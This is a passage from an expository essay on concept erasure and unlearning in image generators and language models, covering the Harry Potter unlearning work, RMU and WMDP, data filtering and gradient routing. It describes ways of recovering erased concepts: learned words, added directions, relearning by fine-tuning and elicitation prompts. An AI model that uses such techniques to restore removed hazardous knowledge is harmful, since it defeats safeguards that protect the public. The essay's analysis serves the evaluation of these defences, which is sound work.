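Five of the six methods changed only cross-attention, the connection between the prompt and the picture. Adding a direction inside the network bypasses that connection, so if the concept returns, this shows that the model can still draw it but not that the prompt can still trigger it. ESD-u changed the other layers instead. If this explanation is right, its erasure should be harder to reverse, and for cats it was. They came back 10% of the time after ESD-u, compared with 62% to 81% for the other five methods. Fire hydrants showed the same pattern, but bicycles came back 100% of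 the time even after ESD-u.

The test supplies a signal that the edited model no longer produces by itself, and shows that the model can still turn this signal into a picture. How much this shows about the model depends on how much the test supplies. Three people judged 20 pictures made with the direction for cats, and 10 of the pictures showed a recognizable cat in the scene that the prompt described, compared with 1 of 20 for a random direction. The direction is the same for every scene, so it can't contain the pose or lighting of any particular cat, and the model must have contributed most of each of the ten cats.

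Other tests supply the model with far more information. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) found starting noise from which edited models generate high-quality pictures of erased concepts, and concluded that the information persists in the model. But Stable Diffusion's starting noise has 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed version of a finished picture. Noise computed backward from a picture of a church could therefore contain much of the information in that picture.

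The search for an invented word is somewhere in between. A single word vector is far too small to hold a picture, but the technique was first used to teach image generators new things, such as what a user's own toy looks like. A model that had never seen a garbage truck might learn a word for one by combining what it had learned about trucks and trash, so the search could teach the concept instead of finding it. Retraining carries a greater risk of this. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, judge erasure by whether a small amount of further training brings the concept back, but if that training uses pictures of the concept, it could teach the concept again.

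The best control would be a model that never learned the concept. Write r for a test's success rate. The share of the ability that survived the erasure is then roughly

(r(edited) − r(never learned)) / (r(original) − r(never learned))

Under the word search, the model edited with UCE drew the erased objects 71.2% of the time. Suppose the original model would draw them 78% of the time under the same search. If a model that had never seen the objects would draw them 30% of the time, then 86% of the ability survived UCE, but if it would draw them 65% of the time, only 48% survived. Training a large generator for this comparison would be expensive, but a small one would give some idea of how much the search adds.

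Without that control, comparing edited models with each other is safer than interpreting any single rate on its own. The same kind of word search recovered more from the model edited with UCE than from the one edited with gradient ascent, where it recovered almost nothing. UCE had therefore left behind something that gradient ascent had removed or blocked.

### How much of a cat has to come back?

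Some of the recovered pictures in SAE-Audit contain cat fur but no cat. For bicycles, the four methods that scored 100% all failed a check on whether the rest of the scene survived, because repeated bicycle frames replaced the person in the prompt. Shi and colleagues describe high scores that come from destroying the scene as "substitution rather than recovery".

If "cat" had a classical definition, the answer would be easy. The concept would be back when every defining attribute was back, and fur alone would count for nothing. For a concept that is a cluster of attributes, someone has to choose how many are enough. Suppose a concept has four attributes, and a recovery test brings back each one half the time, independently of the others. The measured recovery rate then depends on the rule:

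| Attributes required | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| All four | 6% |
| At least three | 31% |
| At least two | 69% |
| At least one | 94% |

The model is the same in every row, so a published recovery rate for a cluster concept is hard to interpret without the rule. A detector applies a rule that nobody has written down. If it adds up evidence as Hampton's version of the prototype account does, a large area of fur might be enough to pass its threshold, even without ears or legs.

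The fur may not even mean that erasure failed. Dogs and bears also have fur, and a developer who erases cats usually wants to keep dogs and bears. The edited model should still be able to draw fur, and whiskers and pointed ears too, since rabbits and foxes need them. As in the letter example, that may leave only the combination of these features to erase. Even a model that had never seen a cat might then draw something close to one from a detailed enough description. A developer who wants to keep the related concepts therefore has to accept some recovery, because reducing the rate to zero would mean losing some of them.

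I don't think there is a general rule for when a cluster concept has returned, but the reason for erasing it often provides one. With nudity, one exposed body part can make a picture unacceptable, so it is sensible to say the erasure has failed if at least one appears. With Pikachu, the worry is copyright, and the owner is unlikely to object to a patch of yellow fur. With an art style, texture may be most of the style. Shi and colleagues list painterly texture without the requested still life among their failures. Such an image does fail to show the still life, but a painter who objected to the imitation of their brushwork might still think that the style had returned.

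### Van Gogh and Munch

Choosing neighbors is especially hard for styles. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* raises the possibility that erasing Van Gogh should also erase Edvard Munch, but not the reverse. Similarity can't explain this difference because it is the same in both directions. Influence could, since Munch was ten years younger and could learn from Van Gogh's paintings.

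Whether erasing Van Gogh's style should leave Munch's intact depends on what the edited model is supposed to resemble. It could be compared to a model trained on the same pictures minus Van Gogh's. That model's training data would still include Munch's paintings, and it could still draw in his style, so the edit should preserve that style. The edited model could also be compared to one from a world in which Van Gogh never painted, where Munch might have painted differently. Nobody could build that model or say what it would draw, so the first standard is the usable one. It also fits the usual reason for erasing a style, which is to stop a generator from copying a particular artist.

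But keeping Munch also means keeping swirling skies and strong, unnatural colors, which someone could use to rebuild something close to a Van Gogh. The detector would then have to tell the two painters apart. Shi and colleagues had this problem with Seurat, whose style came back in every combination they tested. They rechecked two of those results with "pointillism" as a competing label, and the added label affected the detector's verdicts. The pictures may show a technique of painting in dots that Seurat shared with other painters.

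The paper found that destruction tends to affect related concepts more than avoidance does, which suggests that thoroughly removing Van Gogh's style could also damage Munch's. A newer method seems to weaken this trade-off. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each picture in Van Gogh's style with a realistic version of the same scene, and trains the model to turn noisy copies of the Van Gogh-style picture into the realistic one, both with the original prompt and with no prompt. The training without a prompt addresses P(x) directly. In a recovery test that uses no text, the style appeared 76% of the time with the original model, 46% after STEREO and 0% after VisualErase. Overall picture quality hardly changed, but, as with STEREO, that measure could easily miss damage to related concepts.

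Since every training pair turned a painting into something realistic, the edit may have made the model's Munch images more realistic too. Prompting the edited model for *The Scream* would be an easy first check.

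## Removing Harry Potter from a language model

A detector may confuse Van Gogh's style with Munch's, but readers rarely wonder whether a character is Harry Potter. Yet no list of attributes defines Harry Potter either. Another author could write about an orphaned wizard with a scar on his forehead, and that boy would be someone else. What fixes the boundary is a name and a source: Harry Potter is the boy whom J.K. Rowling's novels call by that name. (The name alone isn't enough, because real people have it too.)

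The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity*, lectures from 1970, that names don't abbreviate descriptions. Aristotle might never have taught anyone, but saying so would be a contradiction if "Aristotle" meant "the teacher of Alexander the Great". People can also use a name while believing something false about its bearer. Many know Kurt Gödel only as the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. If he had stolen the proof from an unknown man called Schmidt, they would still be talking about Gödel, not Schmidt. On Kripke's view, someone gives a person a name, other speakers pass it on, and the name refers to the person at the start of that chain. For a fictional character, the chain presumably leads back to the books.

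A developer can name Harry Potter as the character to erase without knowing which facts about him are essential. But erasing him means removing facts from the model, and his name doesn't determine how many to remove.

### Replacing Harry with Jon

The best-known early attempt is by Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?* They edited Llama 2 7B, a language model that Meta had spent over 184,000 GPU-hours training, in about one GPU-hour. Simply running training in reverse on the books, as gradient ascent does, hadn't worked well. In a sentence like "Hello, my name is Harry", most of the words are ordinary English, so the model might unlearn how people introduce themselves. Their method gave it something else to say instead:

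1. They trained a copy of the model further on the target texts, so that it favored words connected with Harry Potter even more strongly.
2. GPT-4, a larger model, listed about 1,500 distinctive terms with a generic substitute for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon".
3. The original model read the texts with these substitutes and scored every possible next word. The program then lowered the scores of words that the copy favored.
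4. They trained the original model to predict the resulting words after the *unaltered* text.

The score in step 3 is

g = t − α · max(0, r − t)

Here t is the original model's score for a word after the text with substitutes, r is the copy's score after the unaltered text, and α was 5. Suppose the original model scores "magic" at 2 and "art" at 3 after "Jon studies", while the copy scores them at 7 and 1 after "Harry Potter studies". "Magic" then drops to 2 − 5 · (7 − 2) = −23 and "art" stays at 3, so the model is trained to predict "art" after "Harry Potter studies".

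Eldan and Russinovich described the goal as forgetting the link between Harry Potter and magic, not the name. Their method seemed to work. A score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while the largest drop on seven general benchmarks was from 0.440 to 0.414. In the edited model's output, Harry Potter was a British actor, writer and director, and his best friends were a talking cat and a dragon. They found a few leaks. For example, "Hogwarts" still appeared in a list of fictional schools, though the model attributed it to a "Harry Hex" series. They thought the leaks revealed only what someone could learn from Wikipedia.

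### What later tests found

The familiarity score is higher when a model produces the books' vocabulary, which the edit taught the model to avoid. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) therefore also tested the model on trivia questions in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. The edited model's familiarity was 77% below the original's, but it did slightly better than the original on short-answer trivia and was not far behind on questions with two options. Simple classifiers could also predict the answers to easy questions equally well from either model's activations. The edit seems to have suppressed a way of writing more than it removed knowledge.

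The edit also made the model less familiar with English mythology and with the production of the Harry Potter films. Lynch and colleagues count both losses as side effects. The first clearly is, but the second may have been part of the goal if the target was Harry Potter as a whole rather than just the books.

Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, gave the edited model ten prompts, and two of the answers named Harry Potter. One traced "muggle" to "the Harry Potter book series by Terry Pratchett", and the other credited the series to Michael Scott. Ten prompts are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a wrong answer needn't be a sign of forgetting. A person who thought Pratchett wrote the books would still be talking about Harry Potter, just as someone with false beliefs about Gödel can still be talking about Gödel. In a later test, Shostack mentioned a British man who found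 his life ridiculous because his name was Harry Potter, and the model answered that he shared the name with J.K. Rowling's famous character.

The method also worked less well on other models. To and Le (2025) reran it in *Harry Potter is Still Here!* and counted how often completions contained a correct reference to the series. The rate fell from 32.7% to zero for Llama 2 7B, but only from 69.7% to 15.5% for the larger Llama 2 13B and from 54.6% to 22.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The rates after unlearning were higher for all three models when prompts were designed to draw out the knowledge.

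Later methods have had a similar problem. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for single vectors in a model's weights that promote words related to one concept. The Harry Potter vector promotes pieces of "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "Hermione", along with "wand" and "magic". The researchers collected 285 such vectors and checked each by adding noise to it, which disrupted answers about its own concept but not about others. Standard unlearning methods barely changed these vectors. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after gradient ascent was 0.999. Hong and colleagues chose concepts that had a clear vector, so their results don't show that every character has one, and the Harry Potter vector doesn't separate Harry from Hermione.

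### The same person with different facts

With only one substitute name, a model may replace Harry's life with Jon's, or start talking about Jon halfway through a passage. In *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this for real people, such as the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach. They put another person's name into a text about Wattenbach, recorded the original model's predictions, and changed the name back wherever it appeared in them. The edited model should then keep talking about Wattenbach, but with different facts. Kripke thought names work this way when people discuss what might have happened, so we can imagine Aristotle as a fisherman without imagining someone else.

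They repeated this with 20 names and averaged the predictions. If the 20 people were all born in different places, each birthplace gets only about 5% of the probability, and "I don't know" becomes a more likely answer. For over 90% of questions about its targets, the edited model indicated that the information was unavailable.

But a model that had never been trained on text about Wattenbach might well give a made-up birthplace. The usual standard for unlearning is a model retrained without the material to be forgotten. In a test with fictional authors, using one substitute name came closer to that standard than averaging did. A developer may therefore have to choose between a model that behaves like one never trained on the facts and a model that responds that it doesn't know them.

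Liu and colleagues also left out celebrities and former US presidents, because facts about them appear in so many documents and involve so many other people that removing them would damage the model. The same reasoning would exclude Harry Potter.

### A character as a set of facts

*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept using triplets of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort). A concept is an entity, such as a person or an event, together with all the triplets in which it is the subject or the object. The model has forgotten the concept if its answer never completes one of these triplets, unless the prompt already contained the whole triplet.

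Nobody can check this for every prompt, so researchers test two narrower requirements. In node unlearning, the model must not name the target when a prompt gives facts about it, as in "Who defeated Voldemort?" In edge unlearning, the model must not complete a fact when a prompt names the target, as in "Where did Harry Potter study?"

The method doesn't require anyone to supply the facts. It alternates between two kinds of training:

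- The model being edited lists triplets about the target. The original model discards those it considers false and turns each of the rest into ten sentences. Training then makes the part of each sentence after the target's name less likely. The model makes a new list each round, so facts that survived can turn up again.
- The original model writes explanatory passages about the target once, at the start. Training makes the whole passages less likely.

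Harry Potter is the paper's running example, but the main experiment removed 30 real people, one at a time, from Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model still answered correctly, of those it got right before the edit. The "other people" are 20 people chosen at random.

| Model and method | Naming the target | Facts about the target | Naming other people | Facts about other people |
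|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, told to act as if it had forgotten | 22.6 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 84.4 |
| Mistral, gradient ascent on Wikipedia text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 12.4 |
| Mistral, triplets and passages | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 84.0 |
| Llama, told to act as if it had forgotten | 33.5 | 86.1 | 31.0 | 87.1 |
| Llama, gradient ascent on Wikipedia text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.6 | 20.6 |
| Llama, triplets and passages | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.3 | 70.3 |

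The zeros are less impressive than they look because the test scores determined when training stopped. Yamashita and colleagues checked each model every five rounds, up to fifty, and reported the first check at which both target scores were zero. A developer without the test questions wouldn't know when to stop. The real achievement is in the last two columns, where the new method did far less damage to the models' knowledge of other people than gradient ascent on Wikipedia text did, though Llama still failed to name them about half the time.

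A model can still name the target when it fails to complete most facts about it. When the researchers trained Mistral on the triplets alone, it completed only 23.9% of the facts but named the target 80.1% of the time. Someone who tested only the facts might have thought that the person had been mostly removed from the model.

The lists were also far from complete. In Mistral, the triplets covered only 38% of the test facts the model could originally produce, yet it lost all of them. Prompting for specific relations, such as birthplace and occupation, raised coverage to 88%. The target scores were zero with either list, but the fuller one made the forgetting more selective, raising accuracy on facts about other people from 84.0% to 89.1%.

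### Who defeated Voldemort?

The triplet in which Harry Potter defeats Voldemort belongs to both characters. A model that meets the definition can't identify who defeated Voldemort, so removing Harry also removes the end of Voldemort's story. A better method couldn't prevent this, because the definition requires it.

How much the model loses about the other characters depends on the plot. Suppose a story has five characters and each pair shares one fact. Erasing one character removes four of the ten facts, including one of the four about each remaining character. If instead the other four share facts only with the hero, erasing the hero removes everything about them. Voldemort is probably closer to the second case. Yamashita and colleagues selected other people at random, which would mostly miss this damage. Liu and colleagues' test is better suited to finding it because it has 1,826 questions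 about things that the targets' Wikipedia pages link to.

The definition also excludes facts that don't mention Harry, such as that Hermione's parents are dentists or that Quidditch teams have seven players. A model could fully meet this standard for forgetting Harry and still recite the rules of Quidditch.

Even when a triplet names the person it is about, it can be hard to tell whether it states a fact. During the unlearning of Jesus Christ, one of the 30 targets, either Mistral or Llama listed Joseph as his father. GPT-4, which the researchers used to check the facts afterward, marked this as incorrect.

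### Proper nouns and common nouns

Yamashita and colleagues found facts harder to remove than names. They suspected this was partly because people's names are proper nouns, while many facts end in common nouns. To test this, they applied one gradient ascent update to each sentence, masked one word at a time, and measured how much worse the model had become at predicting it. They used only words that came from the facts, not the targets' names, and that appeared once in the sentence. In "Gilad Atzmon was born in Tel Aviv", for example, they could use "Tel Aviv" but not "Gilad Atzmon".

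The prediction loss rose more than twice as much for proper nouns as for common nouns. In Mistral it rose by an average of 0.037 for proper nouns and 0.016 for common nouns, so one update reduced the probability of the right word by roughly 3.6% and 1.6%. In Llama the increases were 0.0093 and 0.0040. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.042 and p = 0.015), but they were only about a third of a standard deviation, so the increases for the two kinds of noun overlapped a lot. It is also unclear which data these results come from, since the text describes the real people and the table's caption names the set of fictional authors.

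A larger problem is that gradient ascent changes a word's score more when the model gives that word a lower probability. If a word has probability p, the slope of log p with respect to the word's score is 1 − p, which is 0.5 for a word at 50% and 0.01 for a word at 99%. If models give proper nouns like "Tel Aviv" lower probabilities than common nouns like "music", the scores of proper nouns would fall more in one step, whatever their grammar. Comparing words that started with the same probability would help rule this out.

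Even a clean result would be about words within facts rather than targets of erasure, so it wouldn't show that "Harry Potter" is easier to erase than "wizard". To test that, someone would have to erase both with the same method and compare the damage. Eldan and Russinovich suspected that the books' distinctive names had helped them, and Pikachu came back less often than bicycles in the image tests. But Liu and colleagues' exclusion of celebrities suggests that fame can outweigh any advantage of having a name. Names are easier to specify than categories because a developer can search for them, but there is only weak evidence that they are easier to remove.

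### The books or the boy

Eldan and Russinovich tried to approximate a model that had never trained on the Harry Potter books. They called it an unwanted side effect if the model also forgot Wikipedia's article about the books. But they were targeting the books' subject as well as their text. About a third of their own training text consisted of synthetic discussions, blog posts and wiki-like entries about the books, and they tested the result by asking who Harry Potter is.

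*MUSE* (2024), a benchmark for unlearning, uses the novels as the forget set and includes a fan wiki about Harry Potter in the retain set. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) still uses this split. A model that can't quote the novels but knows all about Harry could do well on some of the benchmark's tests, but Hong and colleagues would consider it a failure because they want the model to lose all knowledge of him.

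The books are a fixed set of texts, so a program can check whether a passage comes from them. It is harder to assign a fact to a single source. *MUSE* also tests whether the model has lost knowledge from the novels, using questions that GPT-4 wrote from excerpts. But both the novels and the wiki identify Harry's best friends, so a model retrained on the wiki alone would still be able to name them, much as Triantafillou and colleagues' model still recognized circles after losing two of them.

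Forgetting the subject may not require the original texts. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), synthetic textbook chapters about Harry Potter worked better as a forget set than excerpts from the novels. This approach suits someone who wants private facts removed wherever they appeared. A publisher worried about copying would care more about removing the exact sentences, and might not mind if the model could still describe the plot.

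Many fictional facts are arbitrary, which helps with erasure. A model that has really lost the name of Harry's owl, Hedwig, can't work it out from general knowledge, whereas a model that can draw fur, whiskers and pointed ears may be able to rebuild a cat. But a model can still infer some facts about Harry from the rest of the story. If it remembers that Voldemort killed James and Lily Potter but that their only son survived, it can infer that there is a boy called Potter with a grudge against Voldemort.

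## Training a language model without hazardous biology

Removing a character from a trained model leaves whatever the model can infer from the rest of the story. A developer could instead leave the unwanted texts out of the training data. If a concept is just a set of remembered instances, as the exemplar account holds, this should be the cleanest way to erase it, because the model would have no instances to remember. But the developer would first have to find nearly all of those texts. In the small example of forgetting, a memory with one of its four instances left still recognized the category's prototype 96% of the time.

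Researchers have tried to train language models without the biology that could help someone make a weapon. Nobody has a definition of this material that a program could apply, and publishing a list of the dangerous facts would itself be dangerous.

### Questions in place of a definition

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gets around both problems with a proxy. WMDP, short for "weapons of mass destruction proxy", is a set of 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that cost over $200,000 to develop. Experts worked out how an attacker might use a language model, then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know along the way. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question, and the team discarded the ones that seemed too sensitive.

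The remaining questions cover knowledge that is a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of the dangerous kind. The aim here is to remove neighbors, which were meant to be kept in the image tests, in the hope that this also removes the hazard. A model that does badly on WMDP has therefore lost some harmless knowledge too.

Some evidence suggests that the proxy works. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the discarded biology questions private and tested two models on them. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score is harder to interpret because building a weapon also requires combining many pieces of knowledge in the right order.

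### Changing the activations

Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, now known as representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It changes how a model processes hazardous text. Let h₀(x) be the original model's activations at one layer for a text x, and h(x) the edited model's. Training minimizes

average of ‖h(x) − (h₀(x) + c·v)‖² over the forget set + α · average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set

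The first term pushes the activations for hazardous papers along the direction v, and the second keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. In the first version of the method, v was the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", or a similar pair of sentences. A later version uses a random direction, which simply garbles the activations.

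For the language model Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Within MMLU, the model kept its knowledge of college biology but lost most of its knowledge of introductory virology. Li and colleagues had collected general biology papers as a retain set, but the method worked better with Wikipedia text, which was less likely to bring the erased knowledge back. Protecting tigers interfered with erasing cats in the same way.

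WMDP and RMU are still in use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a newer method that scores lower than RMU on the biology and cybersecurity questions and slightly higher on MMLU.

### Two terms from a list of 6,178

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data without the hazardous biology. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens (pieces of words) of web text, then on 50 billion more from a mixture with a larger share of scientific papers.

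To build their filter, the researchers had a language model read 15,231 papers from WMDP's forget set, pick out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, and check whether each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the hazardous papers. This left 6,178 terms, and the strong filter removed every document that contained two or more of them.

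"At least two of these 6,178 terms" is the same kind of rule as "at least three of A to D" in the letter example. It also has the same weakness, because new research introduces terms that aren't on the list.

A less strict filter passed the flagged documents to a classifier trained on 198,184 labeled documents. It removed any document with a part that scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers settled on that threshold, which removed about 5% of the documents in the second phase of training. A threshold of 0.5 removed 2% of them.

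The threshold mattered even more for the web text. The strong filter removed 8.42% of the web documents, or about 35 million, while the two-step filter with a threshold of 0.5 removed 0.94%. The strong filter therefore removed about nine web documents for every one that the classifier rated more likely than not to be hazardous.

### Basketball and antibiotics

O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. On a test set of labeled documents, the list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. They didn't measure the list's accuracy on the training data, but they published a few randomly chosen documents that the gentler filter had removed.

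Some of these are plain mistakes, and a better classifier would keep them. They include a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the COVID-19 pandemic cut short, a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

Other documents are harder to judge. One reviews whether infections play a role in Crohn's disease, and another explains why doctors combine antibiotics to treat resistant bacteria. O'Brien and colleagues count antimicrobial resistance among the topics that the filter was probably right to remove, but a doctor would want a model to know about it. Such documents are borderline cases, like McCloskey and Glucksberg's bookends, but misclassifying them could matter. A better classifier can't settle them until people agree on the labels it should learn from. Even when the label is clear,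 filtering out a concept removes its benign uses along with its harmful ones, as Kale and Harris (2026) note in *ConceptGuard*.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address where the boundary should be. They took the WMDP benchmark as their target, so their filter relies on the judgment of the experts who assembled WMDP.

### What the filtered models had learned

The answers to the original WMDP questions are fairly easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. O'Brien and colleagues showed three other models the options without the questions, and all three chose the right answer for 405 of the 1,273 biology questions. The researchers dropped those 405 from the multiple-choice test. In a second test, the model scored each possible answer separately, without seeing the others, and the most probable one counted as its choice.

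These are the results in percent. "Mixed" means the strong filter for the web text and the gentler one for the second phase.

| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options not shown | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Mixed | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options weren't shown, but kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Knowledge of ordinary biology might also help a model rule out wrong answers.

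General knowledge hardly declined. The higher average in the last row comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

The unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to lose, though. It was only 11 points better than guessing when the options weren't shown, because the researchers had stopped training once it passed 50% on the original questions. The test also favors the filter, since the filter learned from a collection that included the papers behind the questions. If WMDP's experts overlooked a dangerous topic, documents about it could get past the filter, and the test wouldn't reveal this.

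The scores don't measure knowledge alone, either. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology documents to the training data, expecting scores to fall further, but the scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### Learning it again, or reading it in the prompt

The filtered models were also slow to learn the missing material later, substantially resisting up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related papers. That is over ten times as much further training as the best methods applied after training can withstand. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this doesn't take much computation, and that getting good data may be harder for an attacker.

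Filtered models have learned little or nothing about the concept, so they also provide the control that the recovery tests for image generators lacked. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Beyond Data Filtering*, using small models trained on Wikipedia. They counted how many steps of further training each model needed to match an ordinary model's performance on biology. A model trained without the biology articles needed 325 steps, while a model that had learned biology and then undergone RMU needed 50, about 85% fewer, so RMU had mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

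Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, because they had learned to read from the rest of their training text even though they lacked particular facts. Circuit breaking, which alters activations on hazardous text somewhat as RMU does, prevented models from using the abstracts. It also worked when combined with filtering, though no combination withstood every test.

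This limitation could be useful to a company that runs a model on its own computers. The company could give trusted researchers access to a database of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else.

Filtering has worked less well for toxic language. Models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to prompt into producing it after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies like rudeness. That seems plausible, since a model can assemble an insult from ordinary words. Filtering may also work poorly for violence, which seems more like rudeness than virology.

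### When the labels miss something

A model still learns from any hazardous text that a filter misses. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed training on the hazardous text but controlling which part of the network learns from it. Each example normally adjusts weights throughout the network, but under gradient routing, examples labeled hazardous adjust only a small reserved part, which the developer deletes after training.

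Surprisingly, the reserved part can also capture what the model learns from hazardous examples that nobody labeled. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. To see how it could work, suppose a model's prediction is a + b, where a is a reserved weight, b is an ordinary weight and the correct value is 1. Training on labeled examples adjusts only a, and has raised it to 0.9 while b is still 0. Ordinary training on unlabeled examples then corrects the remaining error of 0.1 by adjusting both weights equally, so a ends at 0.95 and b at 0.05. Deleting a removes 95% of what the model learned. If the developer had instead filtered out the labeled examples and trained normally on the rest, the model would have learned the full value from the unlabeled ones, with no reserved part to delete.

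The unlabeled examples change the ordinary weight, b, very little because the reserved weight already predicts them well. This depends on having enough labels. If labeled and unlabeled examples are mixed from the start, b ends at 1/6 when 80% of the examples are labeled and at 1/3 when half are.

Shilov and colleagues measured this in an improved version of the method, which also switches off the reserved part whenever the model reads text labeled safe, so that the model learns to work without it. They trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% as many. It probably kept more than 0.7% of its Spanish ability, since a model learns the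 most from the first tokens it reads of a language. The leak was smaller in larger models, up to the largest they tried, which had 64 million parameters.

Spanish is an easy target because it shares few words with English. For a harder one, the researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. Each article had only one topic label, so articles labeled as medicine or chemistry still contained plenty of biology. They compared this model with two others trained on filtered data. One filter removed only the biology articles, and the stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Their model was worse at biology than either filtered model, but better at the related fields than the strictly filtered one. Both it and the strictly filtered model took 350 steps to relearn biology. Their method needed 5% to 6% more computation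 to reach the same general ability.

These models were too small for WMDP, so Shilov and colleagues measured only how well they predicted text. Cloud and colleagues tried removing virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing just 20 words, such as "virus", "cell" and "vaccine", to a reserved part of the model. Deleting that part at first worsened prediction of ordinary text as much as of hazardous papers, so they repaired the model with a little more training. Even after the model relearned some of the hazardous material, its prediction loss was higher than before the deletion, by 0.18 on the hazardous papers and 0.03 on ordinary text. The increase on hazardous papers was still 0.17 when they ignored the 20 words, so the deletion had reached beyond those words, whereas editing an image generator to remove "vehicle" hardly reached beyond that word.

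Absorption can also capture too much. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues reserved one internal dimension of a model for the word "California". After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Sacramento", which a developer erasing California would want to remove, but also "Oregon" and "Texas", which are other states. The labels work like the examples of games that Wittgenstein's speaker gives, and the features the network happens to learn determine what counts as similar to them.

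### Recognizing what a model never saw

So far, the ideal has been a model that never saw the concept. Cai, Kim and Joo (2026) show in *Forgotten but Recognizable* that a concept can be easy to recover even from such a model. They trained image classifiers without any pictures of certain classes. Then they trained a new linear classifier on the trained network's features, the activations just before its final decision, using labeled pictures of every class, including the missing ones.

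On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the new classifier recognized 75.5% of the photographs from the missing classes. With features from an untrained network, it recognized 4.6%, so most of its success depended on what the trained network had learned from the other classes. More accurate networks tended to make the missing classes easier to recognize. Cloud and colleagues had noticed something similar with handwritten digits, where a network trained to compress and redraw half of the ten digits could also redraw the other half.

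The letter example shows why this happens when attributes are shared. Suppose a model never sees the members ABC, BCD, CDA or DAB, but does see the outsiders AEF, BIJ, CKL and DGH. It can still learn to detect A, B, C and D, because each appears in an outsider. A new linear classifier can then separate members from outsiders perfectly by counting how many of those four letters an item has, since every member scores 3 and every outsider scores 1. Removing all instances of a family-resemblance concept from the training data doesn't remove its attributes if other concepts share them.

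Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose. The new classifier gets its labels from outside, so the network had not already stored the missing class under another name. A model trained without the class exactly meets the usual standard for unlearning. But a company that releases facial features may want to prevent anyone from using them to identify a person who asked for deletion, and training without that person's photographs isn't enough to do this. Cai, Kim and Joo propose editing the released features instead, so that pictures from a forgotten class look like members of the remaining classes. In their tests, this brought recognition of the forgotten class close to zero. The underlying network stays the same, so the protection works only while the company keeps the network private.

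### From pictures to facts

Cai, Kim and Joo did not test language models, but part of their result probably applies to them. A model trained without hazardous papers is still trained on a lot of ordinary biology, and a new classifier could probably use the model's features to tell hazardous papers from harmless ones.

However, recognizing such a paper is different from knowing what it reports. Someone who has never seen a lynx can learn to sort photographs of them because the ears and spots are visible, but a question about an experiment doesn't include the result. An abstract in the prompt is the closest equivalent of a photograph, and the filtered models did well when given one. Without the abstracts and the answer options, they did no better than guessing, and further training restored their knowledge only slowly, so shared features evidently didn't give them the missing facts.

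A model may be unable to infer the result of a particular measurement that is missing from its training text, but other answers follow from general principles. Cloud and colleagues warn that general biology includes much of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon, so a filter might have to remove most of biology to be safe. O'Brien and colleagues' models were weak even for their size, and a more capable model could infer more from the same filtered text, just as more accurate image classifiers made missing classes easier to recognize.

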